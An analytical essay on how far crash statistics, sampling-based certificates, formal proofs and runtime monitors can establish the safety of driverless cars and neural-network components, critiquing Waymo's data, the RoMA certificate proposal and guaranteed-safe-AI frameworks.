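The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The lower bound on that reduction is about 61%, again with the human rate treated as known.

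Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because IIHS included crashes without injuries and studied an earlier period.

IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. Cruise and Zoox, for example, had reported their crashes but not their driverless miles, which no rule requires them to disclose. Even a complete list of crashes cannot give a bound on the crash rate without the number of miles driven. IIHS president David Harkey said in effect that the federal data were not good enough for monitoring a large expansion.

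*Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) reports that some critics object to comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that such braking roughly halves rear-end collisions, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. By those figures, braking alone would prevent about one crash in eight. That can't account for the gap in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404.

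A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, addresses the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's finding that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

The objection about distracted drivers is harder to answer with crash data. Waymo says it can't compute a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It argues that the average crash rate is the right standard for measuring its cars' effect on today's traffic. That is reasonable, but showing that Waymo's cars are safer than the traffic around them doesn't show that they are safer than a careful driver.

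Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same Infobae article that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. The bounds can't show whether he is right, because they cover only the outcomes Waymo counts. A car that blocks a street is included in the comparison only if something hits it. If it causes two other cars to collide but isn't touched itself, the comparison excludes the crash, because police data also omit untouched vehicles.

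### Many software versions in one total

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. The Poisson calculation still works if the versions have different crash rates, as long as crashes are independent, but what it bounds is then the average rate over all the miles:

λ = Σ (miles driven by version v · crash rate of version v) / (total miles).

The version now on the road may be better or worse than that average. Suppose a new version is as dangerous as human drivers and covers 10 million of the miles. It would cause about two serious crashes on average, with a 12% chance of causing none. Even if two of five serious crashes came from that version, the pooled reduction would be 91%.

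Waymo replies that pooling is normal in safety research, where studies of emergency braking combine data from several manufacturers, that dividing the miles would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. These are good reasons to pool when estimating how many injuries a technology has prevented so far, but a guarantee for the next passenger concerns the specific software that will be driving.

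Subtracting the March edition of Waymo's published data from the June edition leaves 50.7 million miles. Over those miles, Waymo had no new serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 7.5. It had 27 injury crashes, compared with an expected 160 for human drivers. If Waymo didn't revise older cases between editions, the lower bounds on the reduction relative to human drivers for that quarter alone are 60% for serious crashes and 77% for injury crashes. These bounds are weaker than the pooled ones but describe the current system much more closely.

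The fleet is now large enough to test a single software version for some outcomes. A version would need to drive about 14 million miles, unchanged and without a serious crash, to show that its serious-crash rate is no higher than the human rate. The fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks. The same test for deaths, where the human rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles, would take about 16 months without a death or a software change.

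Crashes are also less certain to be independent for driverless cars than for human drivers, because one faulty software update can affect thousands of cars. Crashes would then come in clusters, and a long period without any would be weaker evidence of safety than the Poisson formula implies.

### New cities and motorways

Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, but its comparison covers five areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports plans for Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Toronto has snowy winters, while Waymo says that none of the places in its data has appreciable snowfall. Re-weighting old miles can't provide evidence about conditions those miles never included. The same is true of motorways, which Waymo excludes from the comparison because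 it has driven too few miles on them.

In all five areas, Waymo had fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, with reductions ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. That is encouraging for the next city, but five areas are a small sample for predicting results in new ones, and Waymo chose them for business and technical reasons. Even if it had picked them at random from all the cities it might enter, five successes would support a lower bound of only 55% on the share of those cities where it would do better than human drivers.

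Each new city therefore requires its own evidence, and more of it where human drivers have serious crashes less often. With a benchmark like San Francisco's, a fleet would need to drive about 8 million miles without a serious crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate of such crashes is no higher than the human rate. With a benchmark like Phoenix's, it would need 29 million.

### Before the first mile

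Crash statistics from a driverless deployment come too late to justify starting it. Waymo drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public there. Even with no injury crashes, that distance would have supported an upper bound of only about 40 injury crashes per million miles, roughly 20 times today's human benchmark for the city. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many of these cars were on the road.

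Developers therefore rely on other evidence for the first deployment. Waymo checks every software release against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle, its driving and the company's operations, and explains in a safety case why the remaining risk is not unreasonable. It treats its crash data as a later check on this process. If releases that passed have done well on the road, the next one that passes probably will too. This argument is sensible, but its strength depends on how many releases have passed and how different the next one is, which cannot be determined from total mileage.

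Waymo tests its software partly by reconstructing real crashes in simulation. In fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of collisions when it replaced the other driver. Such tests show whether the software avoids the fatal mistakes that people make, but they can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, since no human driver has had those crashes.

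Independent testers can also examine a car before it carries anyone. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had six of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, which they estimated was roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Testers can easily reject a system that bad, but accepting a good one is harder because its failures are rare in testing too. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) also warn that simulation can underestimate risk where it differs from real traffic.

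A cautious operator can limit the harm instead of proving that the rate is low. Zhao and colleagues describe fielding a system under restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows. If a new fleet has serious crashes twice as often as human drivers on Waymo's streets, and drives only one million miles before its first review, it will have about 0.4 serious crashes on average in that time. Over 50 million miles, it would have about 21.

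Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is persuasive if the cars are slightly safer, but demonstrating such a small advantage takes billions of miles. Whoever approves the first deployment on these grounds therefore needs reasons other than mileage to believe the cars are safer.

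## A braking certificate at one failure in a billion: when the evidence cannot reach the claim

Mileage cannot justify the first deployment of a driverless car, so a regulator would want a number from tests done beforehand. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate that would supply one in *Bounding the Black Box*. They point out that the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework from the American standards institute NIST both call for developers to manage risk, but neither specifies an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it.

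Under the procedure, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, q₀, and an input domain, meaning the variations in lighting, noise or wording under which the system must keep working. The developer then runs a statistical tool that computes an upper bound on the system's failure probability without access to the network's internals. The system passes if that bound is at most q₀.

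Levy and Perl illustrate this with a network that brakes for pedestrians. They set q₀ at 10⁻⁹ per operational hour, a figure they borrow from aviation. They divide the camera's problems into glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and give each a share of the allowed risk, weighted by how often it occurs. They describe the test but don't report the number of images, a measured failure rate or a computed bound.

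### From perturbed images to a failure probability

The tool is RoMA, which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, developed for image classifiers. For one correctly classified image, it works as follows.

1. Make many copies of the image, each with small random changes to its pixels. Levy and Katz mostly used 1,000 copies.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the highest confidence score that any wrong class receives.
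3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, replace each score s by (s^λ − 1)/λ, with λ chosen to bring the distribution closer to normal, and test again. If the scores fail again, the image gets no result.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation, and read off the normal curve how often a score would exceed a set threshold. That is the failure probability for this image.

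A second tool, gRoMA (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), repeats this for a sample of images from one category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, 10,000 copies of an image gave wrong-class scores with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The normal curve puts about 4% of scores above their threshold of 0.60, so they rate the network 95.9% robust around that image. But a wrong class with a score above 0.50 already beats every other class. Because the mean is 0.499, the network misclassifies about half of the copies despite its 95.9% rating.

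Levy and Katz count only confident errors because they expect a system with low confidence to warn its operator. Emergency braking leaves no time for a warning, so a braking certificate would need the threshold at which the car no longer reacts to the pedestrian.

### Samples for a margin of one in a billion

Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence in advance. They don't carry out the calculation. Even if the measured failure rate is zero, the margin itself can be at most 10⁻⁹, which requires

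n = ln(100) / (2 · (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

A computer that processed a billion images a second would need 73 years to get through the number Hoeffding's bound requires, and RoMA also makes 1,000 copies of each image. Ordinary pass-or-fail tests would need about 4.6 × 10⁹ successes without a failure, which is 500 million times fewer but still too many for most systems. Levy and Perl warn that Hoeffding's bound is conservative and might keep some safe systems from passing, but at a limit of one failure in a billion, no system could pass, however safe.

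The published gRoMA experiment used 100 images per category and a margin of 5%, which is 50 million times the braking limit. Even the 5% is doubtful. For scores that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the average of 100 images has at most a 61% probability of being too favourable by 5% or more. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz report a probability of at most 0.16%, because they assumed that every score lies within five standard deviations of the mean and estimated the standard deviation from the same images. But the inequality needs limits that hold for every possible image. If the network is completely unreliable around one image in 1,000, those images alone put the failure rate at one in 1,000, yet a sample of 100 will miss all of them 90% of the time.

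### Six standard deviations out

RoMA can produce numbers as small as 10⁻⁹ because it calculates them from a curve. On a normal curve, 10⁻⁹ of the area lies more than six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above it. There are usually no data between 3.2 and 6, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape there.

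Suppose that one random change in 100,000 makes the network fail completely. A test with 1,000 randomly changed copies will miss such changes 99% of the time. The scores can then look normally distributed and give a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, when the true one is 10⁻⁵. Levy and Katz argue that the normality test makes RoMA's scores sound. But the test can only detect departures from normality that appear in the sample, so it would usually miss this one.

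The extrapolation is fragile even if the scores are normal. With 1,000 copies, the estimated standard deviation can easily be 4% or 5% too low. An error of 4.5% would turn a true failure probability of nearly 5 × 10⁻⁹ into a reported 10⁻⁹. The Hoeffding margin doesn't cover this error, because it accounts for the choice of images but treats each image's failure probability as known.

As evidence that RoMA is accurate, Levy and Perl cite *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compares RoMA with an algorithm that computes a small network's exact failure rate by dividing up its whole input space. RoMA came within one percentage point on all six networks for which the algorithm finished, but it underestimated the failure rate on four of them. An error of one percentage point is ten million times the braking limit. The exact failure rates ran from 10.6% to 95.4%, so the comparison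 does not test RoMA on rare failures. For five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the exact algorithm had not finished after 24 hours, so RoMA's accuracy on them is unknown.

Levy and Perl concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. They also concede that RoMA can't support a certificate when the scores aren't normally distributed, which happens for language models when the changes are typing errors. Fewer than 13% of Levy and Katz's test images had normal scores before the transformation. After it, RoMA gave a result for 82% to 90% of the images, depending on the experiment.

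When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest counting every possible input, which is rarely feasible, or narrowing the input domain until the scores become normal. Narrowing is hard to reconcile with their own procedure, in which the authority is supposed to choose the domain according to what the car will meet on the road. A developer who may shrink the domain afterwards will certify the conditions in which the tool works. However, Levy and Perl do require the certificate to name the excluded regions.

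### Cases left out and rates per hour

gRoMA only tests images that the network classifies correctly before anyone changes them. In the published experiment the network had an accuracy of 93.7%, so it got 6.3% of test images wrong without any disturbance, and those errors don't enter the robustness scores of 99.5% to 99.9%. SMIRK's detector missed 3.4% of the pedestrian images within 50 m. gRoMA would discard those images and measure how stable the detector is on the remainder.

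The total failure probability for a random image is

q = P(wrong before the change) + P(right before the change) · P(wrong after it, if right before),

if a network that gets the original wrong also gets its changed copies wrong. RoMA estimates only the last factor. To bring q down to 10⁻⁹, the first term has to be below 10⁻⁹ as well, and showing that takes billions of ordinary test images.

The category in the case study is "pedestrian detected", so the test also does not measure ghost braking. Measuring it would require a second test on images without a pedestrian.

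RoMA also gives a probability per changed image, while the limit is per hour. If the camera took ten images a second and every misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The right limit per image could be far less strict, but it depends on how often pedestrians appear and, as with the aircraft's traffic detector, on how misses cluster. Levy and Perl's weights describe how often each disturbance occurs and don't convert a probability per image into one per hour.

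The paper calls its case study a structured proof of concept and says that full validation would need a real deployed system. The case study is a reasonable description of a procedure, but it doesn't show that any braking network could earn the certificate.

### Fixing the limit before the test

These objections don't undermine the division of labour. The public and its representatives should decide how many missed pedestrians are tolerable. Levy and Perl compare this decision to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in return for mobility. If the authority publishes q₀ and the input domain beforehand, the developer can't pick a limit that the product happens to meet, and anyone can repeat the test. Levy and Perl also require a new test after every material update.

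None of this depends on RoMA. An authority could set q₀ at one failure in 1,000 emergencies, and a developer could meet it at 99% confidence by running 4,603 random emergency tests without a failure. The authority should also fix the confidence level, which Levy and Perl don't list among the authority's decisions. A developer who could choose 60% instead of 99% would need only a fifth as many tests.

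Setting the limit in public might also lead people to question 10⁻⁹. RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles amounts to about 270 deaths per billion hours at 25 mph. A braking failure causes harm only if someone is in front of the car and the driver doesn't react, so a system with a much higher failure rate could still make the roads safer.

### The argument from 1993

The same difficulty arises with conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed to fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this limit runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester would wait over a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

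Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults that testers have found and repaired. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

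Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. In their example, a command and control system's total testing time was 22 times its current mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would rule that out.

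They don't think the requirement is absurd. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they note that the aviation requirement excludes software faults. According to Levy and Perl, aviation instead certifies software through code review, analysis of the program's structure and a traceable development process. The aviation figure is therefore a poor precedent for a certificate that rests on sampling.

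Butler and Finelli accept that testers can compress centuries of use into a short time for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, a test that would otherwise take over a million years would take 16 days. They exclude such systems because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second.

An emergency brake falls partly under this exception. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian emergency once in 10,000 hours. A missed-braking rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour then corresponds to one failure in 100,000 emergencies. About 460,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would establish that rate at 99% confidence, if the simulator is realistic. The exception does not cover ghost braking, because the car can brake without cause at any moment, so the evidence has to cover 4.6 billion hours.

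Another reply is to rely on prior confidence, but testing can hardly add to that confidence at this level. An assessor might start out 90% sure that a system is perfect. After a million tests without a failure, the conservative Bayesian formula allows the assessor to be only 90.01% sure that the system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, responds to a broader pessimism about whether software reliability can be quantified. He argues that engineers can do so in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who never try may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the 1993 papers, which accept modest claims and object to extreme ones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety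 level but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Ladkin (2005) advises giving up claims of very low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

### Redundant channels

If testing can support 10⁻⁶ but not 10⁻¹², engineers might multiply two moderate numbers. Suppose that three teams write separate programs, the majority decides, and each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

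3q² − 2q³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹².

At one run per second, that gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli show how much this figure depends on assuming that the programs fail independently. Without that assumption, the same three programs could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

Programs written by different people tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks can fail together too. If three networks all learn from images without anyone in work clothes, all three may miss a construction worker.

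A feasible test cannot establish independence either. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low. Without an assumption about dependence, tests of the separate programs show only that two of them fail together no more often than the better of the two fails alone.

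### Importance sampling

Testers can also look for failures where they expect them. In importance sampling, they draw cases from a distribution g that produces failures more often than the operational distribution f. They then weight each failure by f(x)/g(x), the same ratio that Wiesbrock applies to old test cases, so the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), summed over the failures.

Suppose that blinding glare occurs in one image in a million, and that the network fails on one glare image in 1,000 and on no other images. The true failure rate is 10⁻⁹. If a tester uses 200,000 images and half of them have glare, the tester will see about 100 failures, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate will be close to 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 100 billion images to produce as many failures.

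But the tester doesn't know that the network never fails on ordinary images. Testing 100,000 of them without a failure only shows, at 99% confidence, that the failure rate there is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The upper bound for the whole domain is therefore over 40,000 times the estimate. A single failure among the ordinary images would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. The estimate should jump when the tester finds an unexpected failure, although Levy and Katz give this sensitivity to a few heavily weighted samples as a reason to prefer RoMA.

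Related methods make the search more efficient. The cross-entropy method adjusts g as the tester finds failures, and multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones, such as a car first coming within ten metres of a pedestrian and then within five. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that these methods usually yield a point estimate or an approximate interval. A certificate also requires a finite-sample bound, or a confidence sequence if the results influence when the tester stops. Such bounds exist when the weights have a known maximum.

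### Proof for most inputs, sampling for the rest

A proof can cover the ordinary cases that importance sampling leaves open. Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, divides a program's inputs into regions and uses an automated solver to try to prove that the program always behaves correctly in each one. Regions where the solver succeeds contribute no uncertainty, so DiSE samples only from the others, each separately.

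In their illustration, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. One call to the solver proves that it cannot fail on the other 99.43%. The tester can then draw every sample from the inputs of 50 or more, where each provides about 176 times as much evidence as a sample from all inputs would.

If w is the share of use that remains unproved and q_R the failure rate within it, the total failure rate is w · q_R. At 99% confidence, a limit of 10⁻⁹ then requires these numbers of failure-free tests:

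| Share of use left unproved | Tests in that region |
|---|---|
| All of it | 4.6 billion |
| One in 1,000 | 4.6 million |
| One in a million | 4,600 |
| One in a billion | none |

Ray and Thakkar make the same calculation at 95% confidence, but it is only arithmetic, and they haven't certified a program to 10⁻⁹. In their experiments, DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 small benchmark programs. Its typical interval was wider than plain sampling's, which does well when a program rarely fails and the required precision is modest.

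The calculation also assumes that engineers know w exactly. If they don't, they can estimate it from recordings of real use, which need no labels. Suppose that none of 460,000 independent recordings falls in the unproved region, and that 46,000 tests within the region produce no failure. Then w is below 10⁻⁵ and q_R is below 10⁻⁴, each at 99% confidence, so their product is below 10⁻⁹ at 98% confidence. This takes about half a million cases instead of 4.6 billion, but only because a proof covers everything outside the region.

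Nobody can yet supply that proof for a pedestrian detector. DiSE works on ordinary programs with whole-number inputs, and the exact algorithm in the RoMA comparison already ran out of time on networks of about 300 neurons. Nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so there is also no precise claim to prove. A solver can prove that small changes to a particular image don't alter the network's output, but this leaves out nearly all the images a car's camera will capture.

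Proof is more promising for a simple backup, such as a conventional program that brakes when radar reports an obstacle too close ahead. Such a program might contain no faults, which eases the independence problem. Whether it has a fault is settled before the car sets off, so it can't depend on which emergency the network fails in. If the network fails in one emergency in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the program is faulty, the chance that both fail in an emergency is at most one in 100,000. With one emergency in 10,000 hours, that meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for missed braking. However, the 1% is an assessor's judgement, and a proof about the program does not cover the radar, which may fail to detect the pedestrian.

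## Three proposals on what may be called a guarantee

A proof settles every case it covers, while a sample supports only a bound at some level of confidence. Researchers disagree about which one a learned model needs before it should be called guaranteed safe. Bensalem and colleagues would accept a statistical bound on the errors of a network paired with a monitor. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want a proof, or at least a bound, derived from a mathematical model of the world. A third proposal, by He and colleagues, is to require proof that the average risk is below a threshold, which engineers then keep lowering.

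All three proposals respond to the limits of deterministic verification, which proves that a network obeys a rule for every input in a stated set.

### What a deterministic proof covers

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table in less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had earlier relied on tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, so a failure could lie between any two tested points.

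*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to rule such failures out. Each network has 300 neurons, and a neuron outputs its input if that is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise. Once it is fixed which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and a solver can check whether any input breaks the rule. There are 2^300 such choices, too many to check one by one, so the Reluplex solver considers a neuron's two states separately only when it has to. If the search ends without finding an input that breaks the rule, none exists.

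Katz and colleagues checked 171 combinations of network and rule. They proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. In one counterexample, a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. These networks are still a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists 186 problems based on them, with a limit of 116 seconds each, although some originally took days to solve.

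Such a proof leaves no rare exceptions inside the stated set and needs no confidence level, but it does not cover inputs outside the set. For one encounter, Katz and colleagues proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the inputs alters the advisory, and they found a change of at most 0.05 that does. An engineer who checked only changes up to 0.025 would have had a correct proof and no warning of the failure within 0.05. The proof also takes the sensor readings as given and assumes that rounding in the solver did not invalidate the result. Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers for speed and acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

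*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a way to use such proofs in operation. Engineers divide the inputs into boxes and check whether the network agrees with the lookup table throughout each box. The aircraft stores the table's answer for the boxes that fail the check and uses the network everywhere else. This guarantees that the system's answers match the table's, but not that the table gives good advice.

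Camera images are harder because they have thousands of inputs and no lookup table. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) reduce the problem to a single number. They took pairs of driving-simulator images from the same spot, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They blended each pair with a strength s between 0 and 1 and calculated limits on how far a steering network could deviate at any strength. Their largest network has 101,888 neurons, although Levy and Perl call formal verification intractable beyond a few thousand. The calculation is feasible because only s varies at each spot and because it gives outer limits instead of exact answers.

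On one road, the steering error of a network trained only in clear weather was 37% of the tolerance with low sun at full strength but 187% at s = 0.60. A check at full strength alone would have missed the larger error. But the set contains only blends of two images, so it leaves out effects such as rain, which the simulator draws with a random element that two fixed images can't represent.

### A network with a monitor beside it

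Suppose a car uses a camera and a neural network to brake for pedestrians, and a regulator allows one failure in 1,000 emergencies.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any network could earn a guarantee by itself, because failures are too easy to find. They add a runtime monitor, a program that checks each decision as the network makes it. Engineers record how the network responds internally to known inputs, group similar responses, and enclose each group in a box. Some boxes represent correct decisions and others wrong ones. In use, the monitor accepts a decision whose response falls in a "correct" box and rejects one that falls in a "wrong" box. The guarantee has two levels:

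P(err_b ≤ ε_b) > 1 − δ_b for each box b,

P(err_M ≤ ε_M) > 1 − δ_M for the monitor.

Here err_b is the probability that a box's verdict is wrong for an input in that box, and err_M is the probability that the monitor misclassifies whether an input is in a confirmed box. Bensalem and colleagues aim for a single statement, P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, for the whole arrangement, but leave its derivation to future work.

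A crude derivation adds the errors and the δs. With 1,000 boxes and a total δ of 5%, each box gets a δ of 0.005%. Showing an error rate of at most one in 1,000 in every box then takes about 9,900 failure-free cases per box, or 9.9 million in all, before allowing for the monitor's own errors. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using the known points in each box as the evidence. If those points were also used to place the box, they count as training data, and the bound needs fresh points.

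Freezing the network and monitor and testing them together takes much less work. If the monitor accepts no wrong decision in 2,995 randomly chosen emergencies, the regulator can be 95% confident that undetected failures occur in at most one emergency in 1,000. The 95% comes entirely from the random sampling of tests. The bound is mathematically proved, but to apply it the engineers have to assume that the tests are independent and resemble real emergencies.

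The guarantee does not cover what the car does after a rejection. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor could make the network perfectly safe but useless by rejecting every decision. If the braking monitor rejects 2% of decisions in emergencies and the car then fails to brake, the car fails 20 times as often as the regulator allows. SMIRK's autoencoder, a monitor of this kind, caused most of the system's missed pedestrians.

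Bensalem and colleagues eventually want to include the bound in a logical statement about the whole car. A single error rate for the network is enough for this only if the network's failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, they would use a separate bound for each input.

They rank their own guarantee below two others. A deterministic guarantee rules out failure, and a probabilistic one rules it out with a stated probability. Theirs is weaker because the stated probability may be wrong, with probability δ. But they consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in an open environment and say there are no practical methods for obtaining tight probabilistic ones.

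### A proof about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. Their proposal has four elements: a policy π, which chooses actions from past observations; a world model m, which describes what can happen after each action; a safety specification ψ, which gives each policy a value between 0 and 1 in that model; and a verifier, which computes or estimates the value. If the value is the probability of avoiding harm, the guarantee is

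ψ(π, m) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε should ideally come from public deliberation.

For the braking car, the specification could be that the car never touches a pedestrian while it is moving. An invented world model might contain these assumptions:

- The car travels at 10 m/s, starts braking 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian comes into view, and loses 8 m/s of speed every second.
- Pedestrians come into view at least 15 m ahead and walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s.
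- The network misses the pedestrian in at most one emergency in 1,000.

The car covers 3 m before it brakes and 6.25 m while braking. This takes 1.55 seconds, during which the pedestrian can come 3.1 m closer. The total is 12.35 m, less than 15 m, so the car always stops in time unless the network misses the pedestrian. In the model, a collision therefore has a probability of at most one in 1,000.

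The world model doesn't assign probabilities to the different ways of walking, so the proof has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict. The only probability in the result is the network's miss rate, which is an assumption that someone still has to establish, most likely by testing. Deriving it instead would require a world model that describes how pedestrians look to a camera. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help build such models, but engineers would then also have to check the learned model.

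### An average risk that keeps falling

He and colleagues write their guarantee as

S, Env ⊨ E[f(x)] < θ.

Here x is a scenario, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. E[f(x)] is the average of f(x) over the scenarios that occur in use, so it equals the failure probability q. The symbol ⊨ means that the inequality follows from the descriptions of the system S and its environment Env. Engineers first prove the inequality for a threshold θ they can reach, then improve the system and lower θ. They have to repeat the proof after each software update.

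The proposed proof covers some scenarios by formal verification and the rest by sampling, as in the previous section. The sampling takes place in a simulator, so He and colleagues require

(failure rate in simulated tests) + E₁ + E₂ + E₃ < θ.

E₁ is the sampling error, E₂ is the error from differences between the simulated system and the real one, and E₃ is the error from differences between the simulated and real environments. The paper proves that their sum is an upper bound on the risk, but the proof doesn't supply values for E₂ and E₃, which depend on the real world. The probability therefore comes from both sampling and a model.

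Suppose a proof covers 90% of the braking car's emergencies and the car passes 1,000 simulated tests from the other 10%. At 95% confidence, its failure rate in that 10% is at most 0.3%, which adds 0.03% to the overall rate. If engineers can justify 0.02% for E₂ and 0.03% for E₃, the total is 0.08%, and the car meets the limit of 0.1%. No number of simulated tests would let it meet a limit of 0.05%, because E₂ and E₃ already add up to that.

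The formula leaves out the confidence level, although the sampling error can only be bounded with some confidence. He and colleagues mention the central limit theorem as a straightforward way to bound this error, but engineers need the exact bound when no test fails.

| Approach | Guarantee | Main assumption | Source of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic verification | No violation for any input in a set | Inputs in use stay within the set | None |
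| Bensalem and colleagues | Error rate at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ | Tests resemble use | Sampling |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Harm has a probability of at most ε in the model | The model includes what really happens | World model |
| He and colleagues | Average risk below θ | Engineers can bound the simulator's errors | Both |

### Safe or safe enough

A system is safe on the binary view only if it is safe in every possible scenario, and safe on the probabilistic view if its risk is low enough. A brake that fails in one emergency in a million is unsafe on the binary view but probably excellent on the probabilistic one.

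He and colleagues defend the probabilistic view on practical grounds. To their knowledge, nobody can prove that a driverless car will never crash in real traffic, so a regulator who required such a proof would never approve the car. Society already accepts numerical limits on risk elsewhere, such as one in a billion per flight hour in aviation.

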